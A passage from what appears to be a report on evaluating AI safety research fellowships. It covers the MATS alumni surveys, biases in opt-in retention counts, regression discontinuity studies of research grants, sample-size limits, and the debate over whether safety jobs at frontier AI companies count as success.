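Most of the published evidence on retention in AI safety concerns programmes that last a few months. The largest such programme with surveys is MATS, which pairs participants with experienced safety researchers for an initial 12 weeks. Its participants are generally at an earlier stage than finishing doctoral students. Of those who answered its 2024 survey, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. All MATS participants had applied to do safety research, which makes them more like Buterin fellows than like the early Open Phil AI Fellows.

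In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

The 29% doing independent research could be in very different situations. One person may have a two-year grant and a clear project, while another may be writing up old results between job applications. One respondent described working on short-term grants as too stressful to continue. If a funder counted only people with a job or internship, retention would be 49%.

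The figure for capabilities work is also slightly too low, because it leaves out two alumni who chose that option but answered too late for the statistics. Including them would raise the share to 4%. Of the three alumni who chose it, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a model on huge amounts of text, and one of these described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third was at a start-up programme for AI safety. At least one of the three could reasonably have ticked a different box.

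A later MATS survey is harder to interpret. It collected 123 voluntary replies from alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and MATS published no response rate. MATS counted 446 participants when it advertised its summer 2026 programme, so the replies would cover a little over a quarter of them. In a breakdown of 106 people by cohort, between 83% and 100% of each cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation, or about 95% overall, but the accompanying text gives the share as "50–80%+".

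The same table puts about 81% of respondents at a frontier lab. Taken literally, at least three-quarters of them would have to be at a safety organisation and a frontier lab at the same time. A safety team inside a company might count as both, but it isn't plausible that so many MATS alumni were on one. A December 2024 MATS review gives further reason for doubt. Among people who had extended their stay into spring 2024, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so, and 17% had no job yet. That group is presumably cohort 5.1 in the 2025 table, where all four respondents are listed at a frontier lab. Either these four had since done much better, or the column measures something other than current employment.

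Timing is another problem. MATS ran its seventh programme in winter 2024–25 and its tenth in summer 2026, so the eighth probably took place in summer 2025. The 33 respondents from cohorts 8.0 and 8.1, nearly a third of the breakdown, would then have answered within weeks of the programme, or even during it, so their answers would be almost no evidence of whether people stay.

The broadest source is *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a post on the forum LessWrong covering 647 public profiles from nine programmes. MATS accounts for 218 of them, and the other programmes include PIBBSS and three that focus on AI policy, GovAI, ERA and Talos. A preliminary count put about 80% of alumni in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. The author produced it quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement about what counted as safety work, and called it a rough direction rather than a conclusion.

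The post's figures on repeat participation are more reliable. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had taken part in at least one other safety programme. Eighty did so before the programme in question and 72 after it, so 13 did both.

| Programme | Profiles | Another programme before | Another programme after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
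| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA seems to be a stepping stone to other programmes, while people tend to come to MATS later. The author thought it inefficient that over a tenth of alumni went on to another programme at a similar level. One commenter replied that undergraduates often do several internships, and another wondered how many people come back mainly for the money. The share who went on to another programme is likely to rise, because the dataset includes people who were still in a programme.

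Repeat participation in short programmes complicates any count of retention. Someone on a third programme is still in the field, but possibly only because they have not found a permanent job. Doctoral fellowships largely avoid this problem, since a student can be in only one doctorate at a time and the degree takes years. But a student who has lost interest in safety can remain on the funder's list as a current fellow until the degree ends.

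### Who is missing from the surveys

Three sources put retention at close to 80%: the 2024 survey, the LinkedIn count and MATS's advertisement for summer 2026, which gives "about 80%" without explaining the method. These are not three independent estimates, because a third of the profiles in the LinkedIn count are from MATS, and every source that explains its method relies on people who still want to be associated with the field.

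Opt-in samples, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part, mislead when that decision is related to the answer. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, 60 of whom work in safety. If 60% of those in safety and 25% of the others reply to its survey, it gets 36 replies from people in safety and 10 from the rest. The response rate is 46%, and 78% of the replies come from people in safety. The 2024 MATS survey had the same two figures, so a true retention rate of 60% could have produced them. Nothing shows that MATS alumni answered in this way, but the survey can't rule it out.

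The same thing happens with public profiles. The LinkedIn count could include only people who mentioned their programme, and the author estimated that these were between a third and a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni, while the count included 218, and suggested that the missing alumni had probably left the field. The commenter thought it possible but less likely that some had become senior enough to drop the programme from their profiles.

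For a fair comparison, these sources need the same kind of range as the fellows' tallies.

| Source | People covered | Share of all alumni | Reported retention | Range with everyone counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78% | 36–90% |
| LinkedIn count, nine programmes | 647 | a third to a half | about 80% | 27–93% |

The ranges are almost as wide as those for the fellows. Most of the difference between the headline 80% and the fellows' lower limits comes from how each count handles people nobody has traced, so the gap is weak evidence that doctoral fellowships retain people badly.

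BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, avoided part of this problem in its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* by looking up the online presence of all 342 people it had offered a place, including personal websites and blogs as well as LinkedIn. It also used the application forms to establish that 18 of them (5%) were already in AI safety at the start, a baseline that neither MATS survey has. People with little online presence can still go uncounted, but nobody is left out for ignoring an email. A baseline for the fellows would separate the 18 later fellows who already met the narrow coding from the eight who didn't.

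### Asking people what a programme did for them

Evaluators can also ask alumni how much of their success they owe to the programme. The answers help show what participants valued, but they are weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections, 21 with a reference from their mentor and 13 with individual support from staff. Skills were the most cited single benefit, although the page's summary says that connections and CVs dominated and that skills came up less often. The summary is right if CVs, connections and references are counted together, since they received 75 mentions. That would suggest MATS worked partly by helping employers recognise people who were already able, and a prestigious doctoral fellowship may do the same.

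The 2024 survey included more direct questions about results. Of the 72 alumni, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Asked about the effect of MATS, 78% answered that the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. "Possibly" is a very low bar, since someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the work depended on MATS could honestly choose it. Answers to the more specific questions were more modest, with 10% saying that the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months and 8% that it had made the work much better.

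Several things push alumni's estimates of a programme's effect on their careers upwards. The programme itself asks the questions, and many alumni still rely on it for contacts and references. People who had a good experience are more likely to reply. Respondents also have to imagine the career they would have had without the programme, which few people can do well, particularly if it introduced them to their friends and colleagues. One founder told MATS that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, would not exist without it. That may be true, but the founder can't know what else might have brought the same people together.

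MATS did try to counter this by asking alumni whether the programme had done any harm. One had missed the chance to improve as an engineer, another's relationship with a PhD supervisor had suffered, and a third had come away feeling out of place in the field. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without it. Peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value for 82% of alumni, and 72% said the same of their mentors. If doctoral fellows felt similarly, the gatherings Open Philanthropy organised may have mattered more than their modest cost suggests. However, students who need to pay rent for five years are likely to care more about the money than people on a 12-week programme.

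Credit can also be counted more than once. Each of the 139 people who took part in several programmes could truthfully tell every programme that it had been important to their career, and each programme could then report that career as its own success. Doctoral fellows have even more institutions that could claim credit. Meena Jagadeesan held three overlapping fellowships, and Gleave had a supervisor, a safety centre and a funder by the time he graduated.

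It is better to ask participants about specific alternatives. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported what its 63 participants might otherwise have done that season, allowing more than one answer. Independent alignment research without a mentor was an alternative for 24%, and a job at a technology company outside alignment was one for 21%. The first group would have been doing safety research anyway, so the programme mainly gave them a mentor and colleagues, but it may have drawn the second group into the field. A funder could ask new doctoral fellows the same question, with options such as the same PhD on a supervisor's grant, a PhD on another subject, or a company job.

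## Separating the effect of a fellowship from the selection of strong students

A fellow may work on AI safety today because the award made it possible, or because the funder picked someone who was already heading there. Career records look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to use other people's careers to estimate what the fellows would have done if the funder had turned them down.

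Three shares, all measured at the same career stage, make the problem exact:

- F is the share of fellows who are in safety work.
- N is the share of a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, who are in safety work.
- C is the share of the same fellows who would have been in safety work without the award.

The observed gap between fellows and the comparison group then splits into two parts:

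F − N = (F − C) + (C − N)

Here F − C is the award's effect and C − N is the selection effect. The equation always holds because C cancels out. An evaluator can count F and N from staff pages and surveys, but nobody can observe C, because it describes what the fellows would have done without the award. A funder that reports F − N as its impact assumes that C equals N, meaning that without the award its fellows would have been just as likely as the comparison group to go into safety. That would be a strange assumption for FLI, which funds only students who plan to work on existential safety.

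### What an award could change

The largest effect a fellowship could have is on whether a student does a doctorate at all. Without a fellowship, someone with no funded place might take a job instead, and FLI's payments for application fees could help such a person get started. Many of Open Philanthropy's fellows had already enrolled when they won, so the award could only change whether they finished.

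An award can also affect a student's choice of topic and adviser. In 2018, most American students in science and engineering paid for their training by working as assistants, 36% in research and 21% in teaching, according to *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021). A research assistant usually works on whatever the supervisor's grant covers, while a student with a fellowship can propose something else. But this freedom matters only if the award comes before the student has settled on a subject, and Adam Gleave's came too late.

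Independence also has a disadvantage, because research assistants learn to do research by working on their supervisor's projects. One holder of an American government fellowship told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that the department had not supported their proposal and that the award felt isolating because there was no networking among the winners. Open Philanthropy's gatherings for fellows may have made them less isolated.

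Prestige and community are harder to assess. A well-known award can help a student get a professorship or a safety job, but it can equally help them get a capabilities role, so more career success doesn't necessarily mean more safety work. A community of fellows can draw someone towards safety only if enough of its members work on it. Few fellows in Open Philanthropy's first three classes worked on safety, so most of the people a new fellow met at a gathering would have been working on something else.

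### When an award replaces other funding

A fellowship may pay for a doctorate that someone else would have paid for. Graddy-Reed and colleagues assume that students who narrowly miss the American award work as research or teaching assistants instead, and their survey of students and advisers supported this. The fellowship gives such students more time and independence, but they could have done the doctorate without it.

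If a supervisor had planned to pay a student from a grant, a fellowship for that student frees the grant money for something else, perhaps another student. The extra student may well become a safety researcher if the laboratory studies alignment, but would probably work on something else in a general machine learning laboratory. A study that followed only the fellows would miss either outcome.

Another safety funder may have been willing to pay for some fellows. Open Philanthropy and FLI shared the cost of funding the five fellows who hold both awards. If either had withdrawn, the other might well have paid in full, so each award on its own may have changed very little for these five. The two awards together could still have mattered a great deal if no other source of money was available. In that case, adding up each funder's separate effect would understate the total, and crediting each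 funder with the full effect would count it twice.

Fellowships probably replaced other funding more often in Open Philanthropy's programme than in FLI's, because Open Philanthropy accepted students who already had funding. But neither funder has published what other offers its applicants had.

### A worked example with invented rates

The choice of comparison group can change a programme's apparent value several-fold. As an invented example, suppose that 45% of fellows end up in safety work, compared with 40% of near-miss applicants and 15% of all rejected applicants. The Open Phil AI Fellowship's actual cost was about $217,000 per fellow, for a total of 41 fellows.

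| Comparison group | In safety work (invented) | Apparent effect | Additional people among 41 fellows | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | 15% | 30 points | about 12 | about $0.7M |
| Near-miss applicants | 40% | 5 points | about 2 | about $4.3M |

If the near-miss applicants give a good estimate of C, the award accounts for 5 points of the 30-point gap and selection for the other 25. The cost per additional person is the cost per fellow divided by the award's effect, so it is $217,000 divided by 0.05, or about $4.3 million. The fellows' careers are identical in both rows.

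When the effect is small, the cost per additional person also depends heavily on the comparison rate. If 35% of near-miss applicants were in safety work, each additional person would cost about $2.2 million, compared with about $10.9 million if 43% were. A study that put the rate between 35% and 43% would be fairly precise by the usual standards, but the cost would still be uncertain by a factor of five.

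Cost per additional person also leaves out some benefits. A fellow who would have gone into safety anyway may do better work because of the extra time, and a funder might reasonably pay for that. That funder should measure the quality of the work, because retention rates don't capture the improvement.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Regression discontinuity estimates what fellows would have done without the award by looking at people who just missed it. Suppose reviewers score every applicant and the funder supports everyone who scores at least 9.0 out of 10. An applicant with 9.0 is probably no better than one with 8.9, since a different reviewer could easily have reversed their order. If the amount of safety work applicants later do rises gradually with their score but jumps at 9.0, the award is the likely cause of the jump.

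Many funders don't follow their scores exactly. Staff may pass over a high-scoring applicant or fund a lower-scoring one, and winners may decline the award. Evaluators can then use fuzzy regression discontinuity. For example, crossing the line might raise the chance of an award from 20% to 80% and the share of applicants working in safety from 40% to 43%. The line would then decide the award for only 60% of applicants, so the estimated effect of an award would be 3 percentage points divided by 0.6, or 5 points.

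The method relies on nothing else changing abruptly at the cut-off. It would fail if reviewers learned the cut-off and then gave their favourites 9.0, because applicants just above it would differ from those just below. It also estimates the effect only for applicants close to the cut-off. The award would have changed less for the best applicants in a class if they had several other offers.

### Studies of awards to established and early-career scientists

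The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records on unsuccessful applicants as well as winners. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used every application for these grants from 1980 to 2000. An ordinary regression and a regression discontinuity both showed that a grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. Their companion paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), found that a standard NIH research grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, also led to only one additional publication. Graddy-Reed and colleagues put the increase from the research grant at about 7%.

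Publications are a poor guide to whether people stay in a field. Later funding is somewhat better, since someone who wins another NIH grant is still doing biomedical research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) studied people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008, and estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of later NIH research awards by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

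The Dutch research council NWO funds strictly by score, which allows an unusually clean test of a grant's effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs who ranked just above the cutoff for a €250,000 early-career grant with those just below it. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring later success.

| Outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
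|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants, on average. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding line, so the winners' later success doesn't seem to have come from better research. Part of it came from applying more often, although the narrow losers were no more likely to have left academia or the country. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers succeeded. On these figures, the difference in application rates accounts for roughly a third to a half of the 16-point gap.

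Missing out on funding seems to have hurt careers more in the United States. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied scientists who applied for NIH's standard research grant between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. Before the decision, applicants just above and just below the funding line were indistinguishable on every measure checked. In a fuzzy regression discontinuity analysis, a near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6%.

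The near-miss applicants who stayed appeared to do better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. This could mean that they learned something from failing, or that only the more determined applicants had stayed. To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues removed winners with weak records until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near-miss group was still ahead.

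The advantage for near-miss applicants has held up less well than the Matthew effect. The Research on Research Institute's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*, describes a test on more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders. Early winners were more likely to win funding later at all six, largely because they applied more often. One peer reviewer of the full study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, noted that the near-miss advantage seemed to exist at only one of the funders. Another reviewer was convinced that the advantage could come from looking only at people who chose to apply again. Rejected applicants with weak records may be the most likely to give up, which would raise the average of those who remain.

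An evaluator of safety fellowships could easily make the same mistake by comparing the research of only those fellows and near-miss applicants who are still in safety. The near-miss group might look better because its less committed members had left. The comparison should start with everyone who applied, including those who later went elsewhere.

Near-miss applicants who stayed in the system evidently replaced most of the lost money with other grants. Wang and colleagues also found that these applicants received only $0.27 million less NIH funding than winners over five years, although the NIH grant averaged $1.3 million over that period. By the second five years the difference had disappeared.

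The newest study of this kind, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), also found little effect on research output. It examined applicants for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, comparing 408 winners with 406 people rejected at the last stage. The study weighted the groups to match on age, past funding, publications and other recorded traits. Winners had more research income afterwards, but did not publish more or receive more citations overall.

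The 406 rejected applicants exclude another 45, a tenth of those turned down at that stage, who had won an early-career award from another funder. Excluding them makes sense for comparing people who had an award with people who had none. But a funder that wants to know what its own award changed should include them, because some of the people it rejects will win other awards. Leaving out the most successful near-miss applicants lowers the comparison group's average outcome, which makes the award look better.

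Stavropoulou and Viney found that winning an award raised women's citations, with no significant effect for men. Graddy-Reed and colleagues mention that in their earlier study of American doctoral students, an award helped men's research output and showed no effect for women. The two awards went to people at different career stages, so both results could be right, but differences between subgroups are often due to chance. With only 51 fellows, an evaluator of the safety awards shouldn't estimate separate effects for men and women.

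### Studies of doctoral fellowships

The closest parallel to the safety awards is the US National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of graduate training, worth $138,000 in 2021. NSF also publishes the names of applicants who receive an honourable mention but no money, so outside researchers can find and follow them.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared winners with honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005, 3,678 people in all. They matched the two groups on year, field, type of university, earlier publications, and the sex of the student and adviser. The award raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points, in a sample where 85% finished. It raised the chance of a postdoc as a first job by 5.7 points and of an academic research job by 4.3 points, but had no significant effect on the chance of a tenure-track professorship. Winners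 also published more, including more papers with their advisers, which is evidence against the worry that independence isolates students.

Some of the gain in PhD completion may still be a selection effect. Belanich, DeMaio and colleagues (2019), in *Review of National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship*, explain that reviewers placed the top 5% of NSF's applicants in a group that should definitely win. The next 10% formed a second group, of whom about half won and the rest became honourable mentions. Winners therefore include many people whom reviewers had rated above every honourable mention. An earlier evaluation found that the top group finished their degrees at a higher rate than the second, so the ratings do carry information. Graddy-Reed and colleagues could match on public records but not on the ratings, which NSF doesn't publish. Comparing winners with honourable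 mentions within the second group would be fairer.

NSF also paid for an evaluation by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Hoffer, one of the evaluators, reports that 7,014 fellows and 3,199 people given honourable mentions in the award years 1994 to 2011 answered its survey. Unlike most studies, *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014) estimated the award's effect on whether people worked in a field related to their degree. Belanich and colleagues, drawing on research about the programme, put the share of winners in related jobs at between 88% and 93%. These fields are broad, though, and the equivalent question for the safety awards would be whether a fellow still works on computer science.

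Belanich and colleagues reviewed a fellowship that, like the safety awards, has a mission. The US Department of Defense pays for up to three years of graduate study in fields that matter to it, but does not require fellows to work for it afterwards. Senator John McCain had criticised the programme for spending $352 million on about 3,200 people without this requirement. The department had no record of where the fellows went, so the reviewers used public records to trace a random sample of 360 from the classes of 2000 to 2009.

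In a review of a US defence fellowship, 95% of the fellows whose work history could be found worked in their field, but only about 25% worked directly on the defence mission, as staff, contractors or grant holders. Another 37% worked in one of these roles for other parts of the US government. In computer science, about half worked for private companies on things the government didn't directly need. The 95% is like a retention rate that uses a very broad definition of safety work, and the 25% is like one that uses a narrow definition. A funder could honestly quote either. The reviewers said that no other scholarship had similar enough goals to give a clear comparison, so neither figure shows what the fellowship changed.

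### Which findings carry over to safety awards

These studies are probably most useful for estimating a fellowship's effect on whether students finish their doctorates. Strong students usually finish with or without a fellowship, so an award likely raises the completion rate by a few percentage points. AI may differ somewhat, because companies hire some students before they graduate, as OpenAI almost certainly did with Collin Burns.

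The finding that winners apply for more grants could carry over too, since safety researchers also depend on a series of grants. If rejection discourages people, some of the gap between fellows and near-miss applicants comes from harm to the rejected applicants, which the comparison counts as a benefit of the award. In the worked example, suppose that 42% of the near-miss applicants would have gone into safety if the fellowship had never existed, and that rejection reduced this to 40%. The award would then have added 3 points, not 5. Open Philanthropy rejected more than 95% of its applicants, so even slight discouragement could matter. Bol and colleagues suggest a cheap remedy, telling rejected applicants how close they came.

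The evidence on research output carries over less well, because a fellow can publish a great deal on any subject. The studies mostly followed people already committed to their broad field, so they offer little evidence on whether money draws people into a new one. Wang and colleagues checked for changes of research direction and found only a suggestive tendency for near-miss applicants to move towards fashionable topics, which didn't explain their better results. In AI, a fashionable topic could be safety or the development of more capable models, so even a clear tendency would not predict whether applicants would move towards safety.

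Graddy-Reed and colleagues also found that the NSF award had a weaker effect on the most productive students, although it still raised their citations. Open Philanthropy selected for academic excellence and accepted a much smaller share of its applicants than the roughly 15% whom NSF's reviewers rated as competitive. Its award may therefore have changed its fellows' academic records less than NSF's did.

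### The limits of small numbers

The safety fellowships are too small for a study to measure modest effects. Suppose a search found 12 of Open Philanthropy's first 25 fellows in safety work, as would happen if everyone who clearly met the broad coding at the award still met it and no others did. The rate would be 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 67%. Because these 25 are all the fellows in the three classes, the interval describes uncertainty about what the same programme would achieve with another 25 similar students, not about what happened to these.

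Comparing two groups takes many more people. The figures below show how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Without the award | With the award | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | about 1,530 |
| 40% | 50% | about 390 |
| 30% | 45% | about 160 |
| 40% | 60% | about 100 |
| 40% | 70% | about 40 |

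Detecting the 5-point effect in the worked example would require about 1,530 fellows and as many near-miss applicants. With Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows and a comparison group of the same size, an evaluator could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 40% to 70%.

A larger comparison group helps only a little. With 41 fellows and 100 near-miss applicants, the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect is about 25 percentage points. Adding the Buterin fellows would bring the total to 51 fellows, but even with an unlimited number of similar rejected applicants, the smallest detectable difference would be about 19 points. The number of similar applicants is also limited, because those further down the ranking are less like the fellows.

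A small study that finds no significant effect would prove little. If about 45% of the 41 fellows and 40% of 100 near-miss applicants were in safety work, the estimated effect would be 5 points, with an interval from about −13 to +23. That range includes awards that drive people out of safety work and awards that cost less than $1 million for each additional safety researcher. A small study that does find a significant effect has probably overestimated it, because only an overestimate is likely to reach significance.

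### The best feasible study

The best study the two funders could do now would combine their applicant records and trace both the fellows and the applicants who came closest to winning. Confidentiality need not prevent this, since RoRI and its partners analysed applications from six funders on a shared platform built for confidential data. A similar platform for AI safety could include any other funder of doctorates in the field.

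Evaluators should follow everyone from the date of application, including near-miss applicants who found funding elsewhere, and assess their work at the same intervals, perhaps two, four and six years later. The two-year assessment would cover each person's PhD topic and adviser, because an award could affect these long before it affects their job.

Public records would be enough to trace most people. In the defence fellowship review, two researchers independently searched for each person, after a pilot had found about 90% of people. NORC's *Graduate Research Fellowship Program Pilot Project* describes software that collected the career outcomes of NSF's fellows from online sources, though a person would still have to decide whether a job counts as safety work. The people who make this judgement shouldn't know who won a fellowship. Researchers list awards on their websites, so someone else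 would first have to remove those lines from the copies used for the judgement.

Evaluators should code the work proposed in each application, once narrowly and once broadly, before anyone looks at the applicant's later career. They could then compare fellows with applicants who were nearly selected and had proposed similar work, which would make the estimate somewhat more precise by removing some of the random variation.

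For the old classes, all of this depends on whether the funders kept their reviewers' scores or at least a list of finalists. The US government's budget office raised a similar issue in 2011, when it advised NSF to start scrutinising data on applicants and selection for future cohorts, according to a memo about the NORC evaluation (NSF, 2011). If no scores survive, the evaluators could use shortlists or interview records, though the groups would then be less alike.

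For future classes, a funder could accept the applicants whom reviewers clearly prefer, reject the clearly weaker ones, and choose by lot among those the reviewers can't separate. Selection would then not bias a comparison between the winners and losers of the draw. But FLI has never chosen more than eight PhD fellows in a year, and at eight a year it would take 20 years to reach 160 winners, even if every place went into the draw.

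Changes in the number of awards offer a weaker test. *Measuring the Impact of the NSF GRFP in Engineering* (2026) reports that the NSF programme usually makes about 2,000 awards a year but made 1,500 in 2025. Some of the applicants it rejected that year would have won in a normal year, so they would make a good comparison group if researchers could identify them. Open Philanthropy's closure and FLI's pause created years without awards. But demand for safety researchers changes quickly, so a difference in outcomes between students who started in 2021 and in 2024 could have many causes other than the fellowship.

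Interviews with near-miss applicants could produce useful results much sooner. Evaluators could ask 100 of them whether they did the doctorate they had proposed, with the same adviser, and who paid for it. If 90 had done that doctorate without the award, the 95% interval for that share would be about 83% to 94%. Only about 6% to 17% of near-miss applicants would then have needed an award to do their planned doctorate, and most of any remaining effect would have to come from extra time, prestige or community.

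## Whether a job at a frontier AI company counts as success

Even a well-run study of near-miss applicants would need a rule for classifying people who do safety research at a frontier AI company. Under the narrow coding, such a job counts as retention, but FLI thinks taking it does more harm than good. Open Philanthropy's published aims don't rule out company work, so if one of the five people who hold both awards took such a job, it could be a success for Open Philanthropy and a failure for FLI.

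### FLI's pledge

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) considers moving from its fellowship to a company that is in the race and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation a net negative for humanity, "even on a safety team". Fellows must confirm that they know this view, but they don't have to agree with it. They pledge that if they take such a job within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their pre-tax pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and FLI both accept. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* sets the same condition for postdocs.

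The Future of Life Institute says the pledge is meant to create a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. People with stock options gain when the company's products sell, which gives them a reason to judge those products safe. The pledge only halves that interest, because fellows keep half of their options. Fellows also give up the same share of pay whether they test models for deception or make them more capable, so the pledge gives those set on joining a company no reason to prefer the safety team.

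Half of a company salary can still be more than an academic salary. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes a programme that serves as an entry point to the industry. Its rate comes to about $200,000 a year, and half of that is $100,000, compared with the $80,000 FLI pays its own postdocs. Some companies have offered top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The pledge might sway a fellow choosing between a company and a well-paid non-profit, but it would probably not stop one who mainly wanted the money.

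FLI has not published a start date for the clause. CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) lists a stipend, research money and help with application fees but no pledge, though a short notice could have left one out. The current wording includes xAI, founded in 2023, so it must be newer than the class of 2022. It was on FLI's postdoctoral page by early November 2025. An earlier version may have existed, and it is unclear whether FLI asked existing fellows to accept the new one.

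Web searches found no public debate about the pledge and no fellow who has donated under it or turned down a job because of it. This is unsurprising because Zhijing Jin, the only Buterin fellow on record as having finished, is a professor. Later cases could be hard to settle. The two years run from "completing" the fellowship, which may not describe a student who quits halfway through to join a company. FLI names five companies as examples, so someone would have to decide whether others, such as Cohere, qualify. Because the pledge expires, some fellows may wait to join a frontier company, so a count of first jobs could find fewer of them at these companies than a count taken three years after graduation.

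### The argument that safety teams help build stronger AI

The Future of Life Institute's fellowship pages state its conclusion with almost no argument. Its newsletter *Where are the safety teams?* accuses the companies of sacrificing safety for the AI race, and another, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, questions whether Anthropic has kept its own safety pledge. Even if both complaints are correct, a safety researcher at one of these companies could still do some good.

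Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, makes a fuller case. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made AI more capable over the past decade, and that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, three alignment researchers, saw the method as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people can't check. At each of the three leading companies it also became a way to make a better product:

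- OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The company's testers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some safety-minded researchers also worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly on the theory that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Ngo calls it the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.
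- DeepMind used it for Sparrow, a chatbot that the company presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that a real chatbot needed the method.
- Anthropic's first paper set out to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. No such assistant existed yet, so the team had to build one before it could align it.

Ngo also criticises the reasoning behind this work. Some researchers argued that faster progress now would use up the easy gains and so make later progress slower and less dangerous. He thinks people could defend speeding up almost anything this way, by assuming that some other bottleneck would hold AI back. He argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended, and don't admit it, shouldn't be trusted with power, though he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He includes himself in this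 criticism, and says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

Some of the history is disputed. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo thinks the InstructGPT result counts against this, but he accepted in the comments that the comparison may favor the smaller model, because OpenAI had trained it on the preferences of people similar to the testers. Other developers might also have built chatbots soon afterwards. But Ngo's examples still show that a researcher can hold a job with a sincere safety purpose and produce something that mainly makes AI more useful and more widely used.

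The argument also matters for people choosing jobs now. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo's series, quotes his list of current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes. The list includes building automated alignment researchers, which he considers very close to capabilities work, and trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI.

### The argument for working inside

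The most detailed reply to Ngo came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is hard for people to check. Marks said he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, and that he should change course if theirs made things worse. He doubts it did. He thinks almost any progress on alignment will help companies sell AI, because many of the faults that make AI a poor product are alignment faults. In his view, evidence that it has helped them therefore does little to show whether the policy made things worse.

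Marks also said the situation could be worse. Current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They can also help with tasks that have no automatic test of success, including safety research. He credits much of this to companies having built AI from language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of it to luck. Neither measured how much the safety work had contributed, and Ngo doubts anyone could do so reliably.

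The most practical reason to work inside a company is access to its internal systems. OpenAI's fellowship gives outside safety researchers credits to use its models but no access to internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). An outsider can test the finished model, but an employee may be able to change how the company trains it. Marks thinks many safety researchers need experience with production systems to find simple improvements and learn how to put new safety methods into practice quickly.

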